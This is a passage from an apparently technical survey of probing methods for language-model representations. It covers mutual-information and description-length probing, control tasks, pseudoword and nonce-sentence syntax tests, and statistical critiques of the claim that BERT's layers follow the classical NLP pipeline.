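where *H(T)* is the uncertainty about the tag beforehand and *H(T | R)* the uncertainty that remains for someone who knows the vector. Nobody can compute the remaining uncertainty exactly, but a probe gives an upper limit. The probe's average loss, *H_q(T | R)*, equals the true remaining uncertainty plus a penalty for the difference between the true probabilities *p* and the probe's probabilities *q*. The penalty, called the KL divergence, is never negative, so

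```
H_q(T | R)  =  H(T | R) + KL(p ‖ q)

I(T; R)  ≥  H(T) − H_q(T | R)
```

For English, Pimentel and colleagues estimated the initial uncertainty at 3.61 bits per tag. Their best probe on a multilingual version of BERT reduced it to 0.23 bits, so the vectors carry at least 3.38 bits of information about the tag. A weaker probe with a loss of 0.50 bits would have shown only that the same vectors carry at least 3.11 bits. On this view, researchers should always use the best probe they can train, and asking whether the representation encodes the structure or the probe learned the task is "a false dichotomy".

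The same framework then raises a doubt about probing as a whole. A theorem called the data-processing inequality holds that no computation on a sentence can add information about its annotation. If *S* is the sentence and *f* is the network that turns it into vectors, *f(S)* cannot carry more information about *T* than *S* does. Now suppose that no two sentences produce the same vectors. Then there is an inverse function that recovers the sentence, and the inequality applies to this step too:

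```
I(T; S)  ≥  I(T; f(S))  ≥  I(T; f⁻¹(f(S)))  =  I(T; S)
```

The first and last quantities are the same, so the one in the middle must equal them. This means BERT's vectors contain exactly as much information about parts of speech as the plain text. The same is true of any untrained network that gives different sentences different vectors. A perfect probe would therefore measure how well English sentences determine their part-of-speech tags, and we would learn nothing about BERT from it.

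Pimentel and colleagues made what they called a mild assumption, that different sentences get different vectors. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) has since proved this for causal transformers. For any two different texts, the parameter settings that give both the same final vector form a set of zero volume. Random initialisation therefore avoids these settings with probability 1, and a finite number of ordinary training steps does not lead to them. The researchers also compared about 5 billion pairs of texts and found no pair with identical vectors. Their algorithm recovered all 100 test prompts exactly from GPT-2 Small's vectors.

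The proof does not cover BERT, because BERT is not causal, and even in a causal model a token's vector identifies only the text up to that token. But the proof holds for both untrained and trained models, so it supports the argument that mutual information cannot distinguish between them.

### What the strongest probes measured

Pimentel and colleagues proposed their own baseline, the control function, which removes information from the vectors and leaves the labels unchanged. They compared BERT's vectors with fastText vectors, which stay the same for a given word in every sentence, and called the difference in information the gain. For each estimate, they trained 50 probes and kept the best.

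On parts of speech, BERT gave a positive gain over fastText in only five of eleven languages. On dependency labels it did so in all eleven. English had the largest gain, 12% of the 4.48 bits of total uncertainty about the label. But fastText leaves only 1.00 bit unexplained and BERT leaves 0.45, so context removes more than half of the remaining uncertainty.

In the other six languages, the gain for parts of speech was zero or negative. In Turkish, the probe on BERT's vectors had a loss of 0.36 bits, compared with 0.23 bits for the probe on fastText vectors. If BERT's vectors identify the word, the true gain cannot be negative. Pimentel and colleagues explain that the probes had too few training examples to learn the mapping well. So even their strongest probes measured how easily a classifier could learn the tags from the available data, rather than mutual information. They acknowledge that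 BERT may make syntax easier to extract, and call on others to define ease of extraction rigorously.

They also object that a control task gives each word a single tag, which makes a lookup table the ideal solution, whereas in real English a word like "love" can be a noun or a verb. Choosing probes for their selectivity favours those that memorise badly, although learning a language involves a lot of memorising. On the errors with words like "Systems", Pimentel and colleagues reply that the larger probe was more accurate overall and so less likely to mislead. This reply is weak because it assumes that the probe closest to the annotators' labels is also the most faithful to the model.

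### Are the two criteria equivalent?

Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, defend Hewitt and Liang's question with the same mathematics. They write the probe's loss as

```
H_q(T | R)  =  H(T) − I(T; R) + KL(p ‖ q)
```

The loss can be low because the vectors carry a lot of information, or because the probe comes close to the true probabilities. The formula has a separate term for each, so it makes sense to ask which one accounts for a good score. If trained and untrained networks both preserve the sentence, *I(T; R)* is the same for both, and any difference between their scores must come from the last term, which measures how far the probe is from the true probabilities. Pimentel and colleagues treat that term as estimation error, but it contains everything a probe can reveal about the effect of training.

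Zhu and Rudzicz also argue that selectivity (measured in loss instead of accuracy) and the gain have almost the same error, and should therefore favour the same probes. Their derivation assumes that the control labels are independent of the vectors. But Hewitt and Liang's control labels depend on the word, which the vectors identify. A probe gets 93% of these labels right, which would be impossible if they were independent of the vectors.

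The experiments do not show much agreement either. Zhu and Rudzicz tried more than 10,000 probe settings on English, French and Spanish. The rank correlations between the two criteria were 0.16, 0.09 and 0.14, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relation. These correlations are weak, and a researcher who switched criteria would often end up with a different probe. Zhu and Rudzicz describe the agreement as high because the accuracy and loss versions of a single criterion correlated no better, at 0.06 to 0.18, but those correlations are weak too.

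### Counting the bits

Zhang and Bowman's results with 1% of the data suggest that we could instead measure how much effort it takes to learn the labels. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, express this effort as the number of bits that a sender, who has the vectors and their labels, needs to transmit all the labels to a receiver who has only the vectors. A pattern linking vectors to labels shortens the message, especially if a probe can learn the pattern from fewer examples.

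In the version called the online code, the sender transmits the labels in blocks. Nobody has a probe at first, so the first block costs the full log₂ *K* bits per label, where *K* is the number of possible labels. Sender and receiver then train identical probes on that block, and the sender uses the probe's probabilities to encode the next one. A label to which the probe gives probability *p* costs −log₂ *p* bits. Both sides retrain on everything sent so far and continue. If the blocks end at examples *t₁*, *t₂*, …, *t_S*, and *θ_i* stands for the probe trained on the first *t_i* examples, the total is

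```
L  =  t₁ log₂ K  −  Σ_{i=1}^{S−1}  Σ_{j in block i+1}  log₂ p(y_j | x_j, θ_i)
```

where *x_j* is the vector of example *j* and *y_j* its label. Here is an invented example with 800 words and 16 possible tags, for two sets of vectors, A and B:

| Words in the block | Probe trained on | A: bits per tag | A: total | B: bits per tag | B: total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | nothing | 4.00 | 400 | 4.00 | 400 |
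| 101–200 | 100 words | 1.00 | 100 | 3.00 | 300 |
| 201–400 | 200 words | 0.50 | 100 | 2.00 | 400 |
| 401–800 | 400 words | 0.25 | 100 | 0.25 | 100 |
| All | | | 700 | | 1,200 |

By the last block the two probes predict equally well, so an ordinary comparison of final scores would show no difference between them. The code for B is much longer because its probe needed more examples to predict that well. Without a probe, encoding the 800 tags would take 3,200 bits.

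Voita and Titov applied this to Hewitt and Liang's tagging tasks, using ELMo and a probe with two hidden layers. Code lengths are in thousands of bits.

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, control tags | Code, real tags | Code, control tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7 | 96.3 | 173 | 302 |
| 1 | 97.5 | 91.9 | 96 | 515 |
| 2 | 97.3 | 89.4 | 115 | 717 |

At layer 0, the probe is more accurate on the random tags than on the real ones, but the random tags need a far longer code. Voita and Titov repeated the layer-0 comparison with ten probe designs. Accuracy was higher on the random tags in eight of them, but the code was shorter for the real tags in all ten. Ranking layers 1 and 2 by accuracy gave different orders with different random seeds, but ranking them by code length did not.

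A second version, the variational code, also counts the bits needed to describe the probe itself and prunes units that save fewer bits than they take to describe. It gave similar results. Starting from two hidden layers of 1,000 units each, the probes kept between 33 and 75 units per hidden layer for real tags and between 137 and 481 for control tags.

Untrained networks still do fairly well by this measure. In separate edge-probing experiments, Voita and Titov kept ELMo's word vectors and replaced the weights above them with random ones. For parts of speech, the online code was 462 thousand bits long with the word vectors alone, 294 thousand with the untrained network, and 192 thousand with ELMo's first layer. The untrained network therefore achieved 62% of the reduction that ELMo's first layer achieved by using context. The figure is 68% for dependency labels but only 12% for constituent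 labels, where most of the reduction came from training.

### Information that a probe can use

Description length takes effort into account, but it doesn't settle what kind of probe to use. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) makes that choice part of the definition. An encrypted message about an opponent's plans has high mutual information with those plans, yet it is worthless to someone who cannot decrypt it. Usable information counts only what a given family of predictors, *V*, can extract:

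```
H_V(T | R)  =  the lowest average loss that any predictor in V achieves from R

I_V(R → T)  =  H_V(T) − H_V(T | R)
```

If *V* contains every possible function, this is ordinary mutual information. If *V* contains only linear probes, the data-processing inequality no longer applies, and a network can increase the usable information about a property such as syntax by putting it into a form that linear probes can read, much as decryption makes a message readable.

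In *Conditional probing*, Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) use this definition to answer Pimentel and colleagues. They accept the argument about mutual information and conclude that probing should not try to estimate it. Their example is a code that gives every sentence its own whole number. The number carries as much information about the sentence's grammar as BERT's vectors do, but no simple probe could extract it. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) draws the same distinction for recovering a prompt from a model's vectors, where there is one right answer and the hard part is computing it efficiently.

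Hewitt and colleagues also found a fault in the usual baselines. Subtracting the score of static word vectors from the score of a representation penalises the representation for anything it has lost. Suppose that word identity alone gives 90% accuracy on parts of speech. A representation that encodes the tags of ambiguous words and nothing else might give 30%, and the two together 98%. Simple subtraction gives −60 points, as though the representation were useless. Conditional probing instead gives the probe the baseline *B* both times, once with the representation and once with zeros in its place:

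```
score([B; R]) − score([B; 0])
```

In the example the result is 98 − 90, or 8 points, which is what the representation adds.

In RoBERTa, BERT's successor, part-of-speech information appears to fade in the later layers when measured by ordinary subtraction. With conditional probing, the part that word identity cannot supply persists much deeper into the network, so what fades is mostly information that was already available at layer 0. Both methods show the same pattern for named entities and sentiment.

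### What "encoded" can mean

In the sense of mutual information, any network that keeps sentences distinct encodes their parts of speech, however useless its vectors are in practice. The claim says something about a model only once it specifies a kind of probe, an amount of training data and a baseline. For ELMo's two contextual layers, the choice of measure can even reverse the answer:

| Measure for parts of speech | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Better layer |
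|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of a linear probe | 97.2% | 96.6% | 1 |
| Selectivity of a linear probe | 26.0 | 31.4 | 2 |
| Online code, thousands of bits | 96 | 115 | 1 |
| Usable information beyond layer 0, bits | 0.21 | 0.20 | 1, barely |

The last row comes from a different corpus, so its numbers can be compared only with each other. The results do not contradict one another, because they measure different things. Tags are easier to learn from layer 1, words are harder to memorise from layer 2, and once a probe has the word vectors, the two layers contribute about the same. A researcher who asks which layer "encodes" parts of speech better has to say which of these measures they mean.

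There is no neutral choice of probe. Hewitt and colleagues treat the choice as a hypothesis about the form in which the model holds the information. For the structural probe, the hypothesis is that squared distances hold it. Pimentel and colleagues grant that a simple probe may show whether information is in a form that later computation could easily use. *Pareto Probing* (2020) plots accuracy against complexity and compares the best results at each level of complexity, which avoids committing to one size of probe. Nikoulina and colleagues defend their probe scores more narrowly, arguing that comparing representations of equal size avoids the problem.

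Control tasks remain in use. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) uses Hewitt and Liang's design for part-of-speech tagging, and *Where meaning lives* (2026) makes selectivity its main measure. But studies use the name for different tests. *Refit the Probe* (2026) shuffles whole sequences of labels between inputs in artificial tasks such as matching brackets. Its control probes stayed at the baseline, which rules out a procedural error that would produce high scores from noise. This test does not measure how well the probe can memorise, because the shuffling leaves no fixed link between a symbol and its label.

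A sound probing study should therefore report the linguistic and control scores separately, along with how it assigned the control labels. It should also include an untrained network of the same design, specify which of that network's weights are random, and include a word-identity baseline, preferably a conditional one. Reporting results for several probe sizes and amounts of training data, or a description length, shows whether the conclusion depends on one arbitrary setting. Repeating the training with different random seeds shows whether a small difference between layers is real.

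In *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026) apply several of these checks to two Pythia models at 19 points in training. They use linear probes with three random seeds and adapt the control task to whatever the probe could memorise. For example, for a statistic about pairs of tokens, they assign each pair its own random value.

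One of their probes predicts from the text before a verb whether the verb will be singular or plural. It reached 93% accuracy, compared with 67% for always guessing the more common answer. But a classifier given only the last token before the verb reached 85%. The test sentences all have nouns between the subject and verb that are opposite in number to the subject. The last word before the verb is probably often one of these nouns, so choosing the opposite of its number would usually be right.

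## Do syntactic probes read sentence structure or cues that accompany it?

Much of a dependency tree can be predicted without knowing how the whole sentence fits together. In "The keys to the cabinet are here", simple rules are enough to predict five of the six links: "the" and "to" each attach to the next noun, "are" attaches to the word after it, and a noun that follows a preposition attaches to the noun before that preposition. Only the link between "keys" and "here", which identifies the subject, requires skipping over a phrase.

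Meaning also helps identify a sentence's structure. In "She cut the cake with a knife", "knife" depends on "cut", but in "She cut the cake with a cherry", "cherry" depends on "cake". The two sentences have the same parts of speech in the same order, so only the meaning of the words distinguishes their trees.

A probe could score well by relying on word identity, meaning or how close words are to each other. Any good parser uses such cues, but if a model represents sentence structure itself, a probe should still recover the parse tree when the cues are missing or misleading. Control tasks cannot test this because their labels are arbitrary.

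### Pseudowords

In *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?*, Maudslay and Cotterell (2021) removed meaning from sentences by replacing ordinary words with pseudowords, which look like English words but mean nothing. They call the results Jabberwocky sentences, after Lewis Carroll's poem. In an invented example, "The florbs to the dask are here", the function words and the plural ending still show that "florbs" is the subject.

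Maudslay and Cotterell took monosyllabic pseudowords from an existing database and inflected them by the regular rules of English, which gave 1,361 distinct words. They substituted these for words in the test sentences of the English Web Treebank wherever the detailed part of speech matched. They trained the probes on about 9,400 normal sentences and tested them on about 1,400 sentences, in both the original and pseudoword versions.

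The models were the large versions of BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2. One probe was Hewitt and Manning's structural probe, scored by the correlation between predicted and true distances. The other, the perceptron probe, learns distances whose minimum spanning tree matches the annotators' tree, and was scored by UUAS. One of several baselines links each word to the next. Another ignores the words and picks a tree by sentence length, using the most common links between those positions in the training data. A third gives the probe static fastText vectors combined with BERT's position vectors.

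All three models did worse on Jabberwocky sentences with both probes. The perceptron probe's UUAS fell by 15.4 points on average, but every model stayed ahead of the baselines, with BERT 20.4 points above the fastText baseline. The structural probe did worse against the baselines. BERT's lead over the length-based tree shrank from 0.078 to 0.037, and RoBERTa's from 0.074 to 0.017. GPT-2, at 0.580, fell just below the 0.584 that comes from linking each word to the next.

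The crude baselines do well partly because there are few possible undirected, unlabelled trees. Maudslay and Cotterell point out that a five-word sentence has only 125, some much more common than others. With directions and UD's labels, there are more than a billion.

They conclude that the probes use meaning to find syntax, and that nobody should cite the earlier scores as evidence about syntax alone. They make no claim about what the models encode, since the problem may be that the probes were trained only on normal sentences. Training the probes on Jabberwocky sentences as well would make the test fairer, but there were not enough pseudowords for that.

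The drop may also exaggerate how much the probes rely on meaning, because pseudowords are unnatural input for the model. A tokenizer usually splits an unknown word into pieces, and Maudslay and Cotterell represented a split word by the vector of its first piece. GPT-2 processes text from left to right, so that vector cannot reflect an ending such as "-s" or "-ed" if the ending falls in a later piece. This may partly explain why GPT-2 did worst. Some Jabberwocky sentences also have more than one valid parse. In "She blicked the dask with a florb", "florb" could depend on either "blicked" or "dask", but the score counts only the original sentence's tree as correct, so even a perfect parser would lose points.

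### Real words in nonsensical sentences

Arps, Kallmeyer and colleagues (2023), in *Multilingual Nonce Dependency Treebanks*, avoided unknown words by using real words that do not belong together. They replaced each content word with one that occurs elsewhere in the treebank in the same syntactic context, meaning the same part of speech, the same relation to its head and the same kinds of dependents. For example, they replaced a verb that has an object only with another verb that can take one. They also used rules for each language to fix details, such as changing "an" to "a" when "bicycle" replaces "apple".

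Native speakers rated 73% of the German sentences, 78% of the English and 87% of the French as grammatical. For an earlier method that ignored dependency relations, the figures were 10%, 36% and 0%. The samples were small, with only 30 sentences for French, but the ratings suggest that some earlier tests did not separate nonsense from bad grammar.

Arps and colleagues trained probes on normal sentences to recover directed, labelled trees from two multilingual models, the masked model mBERT and the causal model mGPT. The table gives the percentage of words for which the probe found the correct head.

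| Language | mBERT, normal | mBERT, nonsensical | mGPT, normal | mGPT, nonsensical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 63.1 | 55.8 | 59.5 | 46.9 |
| English | 74.2 | 70.4 | 58.9 | 53.4 |
| French | 76.0 | 71.6 | 69.6 | 63.4 |
| German | 84.4 | 81.0 | 84.2 | 77.4 |
| Russian | 75.4 | 72.2 | 75.6 | 70.2 |

Outside Arabic, mBERT kept about 95% of its score. The causal model lost more in every language, probably because its vector for a word cannot reflect a head that comes later in the sentence. But in a separate English test, RoBERTa and GPT-2 both lost 3.6 points. Probes on static vectors and on untrained networks did far worse than probes on any of the trained models.

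These losses are much smaller than the 15.4 points for pseudowords. The probes and scores differ, so the numbers are not strictly comparable, but the contrast suggests that unfamiliar words caused much of the Jabberwocky drop. However, this test is easier in one respect, because each replacement comes from a matching syntactic context, so a word's usual grammatical role remains a reliable cue even when its meaning does not fit. When Arps and colleagues matched replacements by part of speech alone, the probes did worse. The results on nonsensical sentences therefore show that probes mostly work without plausible meaning, but not that they work without information about individual words.

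Language models can share the probes' fault of relying on meaning. *The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model* (2025) tested models' own answers on centre-embedded sentences, where one clause interrupts another, as in the title. It compared plausible sentences with implausible ones of the same structure, such as one in which doctors deliver mail. As the sentences became more complex, the models relied more on meaning, and the performance gap between the two versions grew to more than 25 percentage points.

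### Neighbouring words

A word's vector also holds information about the words around it. Kunz and Kuhlmann (2020), in *Classifier Probes May Just Learn from Linear Context Features*, measured how much in BERT and ELMo with Zhang and Bowman's test, in which a probe names a word's neighbours, here from a list of 8,282 words. These are the accuracies in per cent for the best layer:

| Word to name | BERT-base | ELMo |
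|---|---|---|
| Next word | 62.3 | 43.7 |
| Previous word | 51.2 | 43.9 |
| Two places away | 24.2 | 21.5 |
| Three places away | 14.7 | 12.8 |

On this basis they propose the context-only hypothesis that the probe uses only the identities of neighbouring words and works out the syntactic label itself. They argue that researchers must rule this out before claiming that vectors encode linguistic structure, and that none of the usual baselines does so. Static word vectors carry no information about a word's neighbours in the sentence, and control tasks measure only memorisation. An untrained network mixes in neighbouring words, but a trained network might outperform it only because training stores the same words in a form the probe can use more easily.

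Restricting the probe did not settle the question either. Kunz and Kuhlmann found that with up to 1,024 training examples, a probe named dependency relations better from BERT's layer 0 than from layer 6, a middle layer. With up to 512, it also recognised linked pairs better from layer 0. Layer 6 moved ahead only with more data. If the middle layers held syntax ready-made, their advantage should have been greatest when the probe had few examples. Kunz and Kuhlmann suggest that the probe first learns easy rules about particular words, such as that "the" is a determiner, and that words are easiest to identify from layer 0.

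The context-only hypothesis is difficult to refute outright, because the words and their order are all that any parser has to work with. Two earlier results make it less plausible as a full explanation. Zhang and Bowman's untrained networks preserved neighbouring words better than the trained ones, yet supported worse tagging. And Tenney and colleagues' probe on ELMo still labelled dependencies well between words eight tokens apart, although Kunz and Kuhlmann could rarely recover a word even three places away. (That probe received both linked words, however.)

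### Repeated items in the test data

Probes can also exploit flaws in the datasets. Ray Choudhury and Kalra (2023), in *Implications of Annotation Artifacts in Edge Probing Test Datasets*, examined 17 datasets for annotation artefacts, which are patterns that let a classifier answer correctly without the ability the test is meant to measure. In nearly all of them, many test items also occurred in the training data. Ray Choudhury and Kalra removed the items that a probe could answer by remembering the same words and label from training, then compared trained networks with untrained ones on the rest. The table shows their results for BERT-base on the Penn Treebank, with accuracy in per cent.

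| Task | Items removed | Linear probe: trained / untrained | One hidden layer: trained / untrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 97% | 83.3 / 24.8 | 84.3 / 48.8 |
| Dependency label | 62% | 78.6 / 33.6 | 86.9 / 44.1 |
| Are the two words linked? | 68% | 64.5 / 63.1 | 86.7 / 80.1 |

For parts of speech and dependency labels, the trained network scores far higher than the untrained one. Ray Choudhury and Kalra conclude that untrained networks score well largely because of repeated test items, and that simple probes may be enough once those items are removed. But the filter makes the gap look larger than it would be in ordinary text. It removes the items that can be solved from word identity, so a probe that relies on word identity is bound to do badly on the rest.

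Deciding whether two words are linked is the task closest to finding a syntax tree, and training made little difference to performance on it. This result reflects the probe more than the model, because the probe received the average of the two words' vectors. A linear probe on an average can only add up a separate score for each word, so it cannot judge how the two relate. The structural probe uses the difference between the vectors and does not have this limitation.

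### Controlled sentences

Treebank sentences vary in many ways at once. In August 2025, Diego-Simón and colleagues published an evaluation that uses template sentences to separate these factors. Besides the adverb sentences described earlier, they used three structures, each with one to three levels of nesting. The table shows two levels.

| Structure | Example | What nesting changes |
|---|---|---|
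| Prepositional phrases | The mouse by the cat beside the fox moves | More distance and more competing nouns between subject and verb |
| Centre-embedding | The mouse that the cat that the fox protects chases moves | Inner clauses separate the outer subjects from their verbs |
| Right-branching | The cat believes that the fox expects that the mouse moves | Verbs lie deeper in the tree, but each subject stays close to its verb |

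They trained probes on normal sentences from the English Web Treebank, using layer 16 of each model, and checked whether the recovered tree linked each subject to its verb. They tested the structural probe and the polar probe, an extension that also uses the direction of the difference between two vectors to represent the type of link.

The probes' strongest bias was towards linking words that are close together. In centre-embedded sentences, the innermost clause is the deepest, but its subject and verb are adjacent. In the example above, the probes link "fox" to "protects" more reliably than "mouse" to "moves". Depth also had its own effect. In right-branching sentences, where the distance between subject and verb does not change, accuracy fell for deeper clauses and recovered somewhat for the last one. Accuracy on an innermost clause also fell as the researchers added levels around it,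 and the model's raw vectors did as well on that clause as the trained probes.

When the probes make the error described earlier, linking the verb to both nouns around a preposition, the false link replaces a correct one, often the link between the preposition and its noun. The error is more common when the nouns agree in number. "The mouse by the cat moves" is harder for the probe than "The mouse by the cats moves", where the form of the verb rules out "cats" as the subject. Making the verb ungrammatical, as in "The mouse by the cat move", also increases errors. The probe's trees therefore reflect number agreement, which is grammatical information. But a noun inside "by the cat" cannot be the subject whatever its number, so a probe that read the structure directly would not depend on agreement. People make similar mistakes with agreement, but they have no trouble understanding a sentence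 with one prepositional phrase.

Predictability also had little effect in two further tests. When the researchers trained a classifier to predict the probe's successes from distance, depth and surprisal (how improbable a word is under the model), surprisal contributed little. In the controlled sentences, accuracy rose slightly when the head was surprising and fell slightly when the dependent was. Diego-Simón and colleagues infer that probes should handle nonsense better than long or deep links. The small losses on the multilingual nonsensical sentences fit this prediction, but the pseudoword results fit it less well.

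The polar probe lost accuracy more slowly than the structural probe as the distance between subject and verb grew. Since both probes read the same vectors, at least some of the bias towards nearby words comes from the probe, not the model.

### Links that nearness cannot explain

Vigneaux and colleagues found that a probe on BERT-base recovers long clausal complements, such as the link between "think" and "needs" in "I think he needs cookies", about as well as short ones. These links span the widest range of distances in their data, and a tenth of them span 17 words or more. If the probe tracked only nearness, every type of dependency would become harder to recover with distance, but clausal complements do not. Across all types, distance and the variety of heads account for 74% of the differences in accuracy, which leaves some room for other factors.

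Vigneaux and colleagues also probed a version of RoBERTa that other researchers had trained on sentences with their words in random order. This model could learn which words occur together, but not English word order. Its best UUAS was 0.093, compared with 0.815 for BERT-base, so knowing which words occur together is not enough to produce the trees. The size of the gap calls for some caution, because a random tree would score about 0.095 on a 21-word sentence, while Hewitt and Manning's probe reached 0.268 from word identity alone. A model that has at least learned to identify words should do better than chance, so something else may have gone wrong with this comparison.

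*Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies* holds nearness constant by comparing questions in which the pronoun is next to its verb, such as "What did she see him eat?" and "What did she think he ate?" In all 13 models (1 to 27 billion parameters), the probe put "he" and "ate" closer together than "him" and "eat" in most layers. It put the pronoun and verb further apart in "What did she expect him to eat?" than in the first question. The differences were modest, about 5% to 20% of the predicted distance.

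The words differ between these questions, so the study also included a test that kept them the same. This test replaced the model's internal representation of the earlier verb, such as "see" or "think", with one from another question. In 8 of the 13 models, the replacement changed the pronoun's distances from "what" and from the following verb in opposite directions, as the study's syntactic theory predicts.

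The study concludes that the models represent distinctions that UD trees lack. That conclusion requires the tree distance between pronoun and verb to be the same in every question, which the researchers checked with a parser whose scheme differs slightly from UD. If the UD trees used to train the probe attach "him" to "see" but "he" to "ate", the probe may have learned UD's own distinction. Either way, the probe distinguishes constructions in which the two words are equally close in the sentence, so it relies on more than their proximity.

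Hewitt and Manning's finding holds under these controls, but in a narrower form. Probes recover structure that cannot fully be predicted from nearness, word identity and plausible meaning, but a high average score does not mean they recover the whole hierarchy of a sentence. Vigneaux and colleagues' counts for the Wall Street Journal development set show that five types of link make up 49% of all links: those to determiners, adjectives, noun modifiers, prepositions and the objects of prepositions. Most of these are short. Links between active verbs and their subjects make up only 8%, so a probe could miss every one of them and still reach a UUAS of 0.92.

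## Do a model's layers follow the order of the classical NLP pipeline?

*BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline* claims that BERT captures the same kinds of linguistic information as the older systems, and that its layers do so in the same order. If the order does match, linguists' division of language processing into stages describes something about how the network computes, as well as what a classifier can extract from it.

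To test this, researchers have to assign each kind of label to a place in the network. This is difficult because each layer passes much of its information to the next, so a label that a probe can read at layer 3 may still be readable at layer 10. Tenney and colleagues used two measures, one of which supports a pipeline much more strongly than the other.

### Two ways to locate a task

Both measures use edge probing. For the first, the probe reads a weighted average of each word's vectors from all the layers, and learns the weights during training. The weights *s(ℓ)* are positive and add up to 1. Their centre of gravity is the average layer number, with each layer counted according to its weight:

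```
centre of gravity  =  Σ_ℓ  ℓ · s(ℓ)
```

The second measure needs a series of probes. The first probe sees only layer 0, the next sees layers 0 and 1, and so on to the top. If *Score(ℓ)* is the F1 score of the probe that sees everything up to layer *ℓ*, the gain from that layer is the improvement over the previous probe. The expected layer is the average layer number weighted by these gains:

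```
Δ(ℓ)  =  Score(ℓ) − Score(ℓ−1)

expected layer  =  Σ_ℓ ℓ · Δ(ℓ)  /  Σ_ℓ Δ(ℓ)
```

Here are invented figures for a model with four layers above the word vectors:

| | Layer 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech, weight | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.15 | centre of gravity 2.05 |
| Coreference, weight | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.20 | centre of gravity 2.35 |
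| Parts of speech, score up to this layer | 88 | 94 | 96 | 97 | 97 | expected layer 1.44 |
| Coreference, score up to this layer | 76 | 78 | 81 | 87 | 90 | expected layer 2.71 |

For parts of speech, the gains are 6, 2, 1 and 0 points, so the expected layer is (1×6 + 2×2 + 3×1 + 4×0) / 9, or 1.44. Both measures put coreference later, by 0.3 layers on the first and almost 1.3 on the second.

The expected layer is low when the probe needs only the first few layers to do well. The centre of gravity depends on which layers the probe weights most heavily when it can use all of them. A label that is readable at layer 1 can therefore have a centre of gravity in the middle of the network if later layers preserve the information or make it easier to read.

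### The order in BERT, and two sentences

Tenney and colleagues found that BERT follows the order of the classical pipeline on average over many sentences, with part-of-speech tags first, then parsing, named entities, semantic roles and coreference. To examine single sentences, they recorded which labels the probes scored highest after each layer.

For example, in a line about sports that begins "he smoked toronto in the playoffs", the probes first label "toronto" as a place. Their label for its semantic role, the party that got "smoked", is stable by layer 2 or 3, but the entity label changes from place to organisation only between layers 3 and 7. This is the reverse of the classical pipeline, which identifies entity types before semantic roles.

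The other example begins "china today blacked out a cnn interview", where "China Today" is the name of an organisation. The label for "today" changes from common noun to proper noun in layers 3 to 5, and the entity label changes from date to organisation in layers 4 and 5. The probes don't label the name as the one doing the blacking out until layers 6 to 9. Here the steps come in the traditional order, although the first labels were wrong.

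Tenney and colleagues conclude that high-level information can lead to revisions of low-level decisions. The timing fits this explanation but does not establish it. A separate probe produces the labels at each layer, so a changed label shows that the vectors now better support a different answer, but not why. In the first example, the word "playoffs" might have been enough to suggest a team without the semantic role. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would have to intervene on the role information and see whether the label still changes.

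### Is the order statistically sound?

Niu, Lu and Penn (2022), in *Does BERT Rediscover a Classical NLP Pipeline?*, tested the published results for BERT-large instead of judging them by eye. They correlated several measures with the pipeline order of the eight tasks:

| Measure | Correlation with pipeline order | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Centre of gravity | 0.319 | 0.44 |
| Expected layer | 0.933 | 0.0005 |
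| How unevenly the gains are spread over layers | −0.869 | 0.005 |
| How consistently the gains shrink with depth | −0.793 | 0.02 |

A p-value of 0.44 means that if there were no real relationship, a correlation at least this strong would appear 44% of the time. The centre of gravity therefore gives no good evidence of a pipeline, but the expected layer follows its order closely. The tested order puts proto-roles and relations between entities after coreference, although the traditional pipeline has no fixed place for either.

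Niu and colleagues object to the expected layer because it weights the gains by layer number, which they call a statistical fallacy. Layer numbers are ordinal, so they give an order but no distances. The step from layer 2 to layer 3 may involve a different amount of processing than the step from layer 20 to layer 21.

The objection is fair, but unequal steps alone would not produce a correlation of 0.933. A more serious problem is that the average doesn't show how widely the gains are spread. A task that gained equally from each of BERT-large's 24 layers would have an expected layer of 12.5, far later than that of a task with all its gains near the bottom, but it would have no particular location. The third row of the table suggests that something like this happened, since gains are concentrated for tasks early in the pipeline and more even for later ones. Niu and colleagues argue that the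 last three tasks have no location at all. A high expected layer for coreference may therefore mean that the whole network contributes to it, not that BERT resolves it late. For all eight tasks, the largest gain came within the first four layers, and for six it came from layer 1.

Negative gains can also distort the average badly. In a four-layer model, a loss of 1 point at layer 1 and a gain of 2 points at layer 4 would give an expected layer of (−1 + 8) / 1, which is 7, even though the model has no such layer. A probe given one more layer has all the information that the previous probe had, so its score should not fall, but it often does. Tenney and colleagues suggested that the extra layer adds distracting information and makes the probe overfit.

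To avoid averaging layer numbers, Niu and colleagues ranked the layers by their gains and used Kendall's τ to compare this ranking with the order of the layers. Kendall's τ is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated, so a high value here means that the gains shrink consistently from the bottom layer to the top.

| Task | Kendall's τ |
|---|---|
| Parts of speech | 0.659 |
| Constituents | 0.413 |
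| Dependencies | 0.493 |
| Named entities | 0.377 |
| Semantic roles | 0.333 |
| Coreference | 0.428 |
| Proto-roles | 0.370 |
| Relations between entities | 0.261 |

All the values are positive, so the lower layers tend to add the most for every task. Parts of speech and relations stand out at opposite ends of the range. The tasks between them mostly don't follow the pipeline order, and coreference even looks slightly earlier than constituents.

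Niu and colleagues call the pipeline claim inconclusive at best. They say the data fit equally well with surface, syntactic and semantic information running in parallel through all the layers, with semantic information spread more evenly. "Equally well" is too strong, since even their rank-based measure has a correlation of −0.793 with the pipeline order. (That correlation treats the eight pipeline positions as evenly spaced, which is the flaw they criticise.) But their alternative does explain why the expected layer and the centre of gravity disagree.

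### Can layers separate syntax from semantics?

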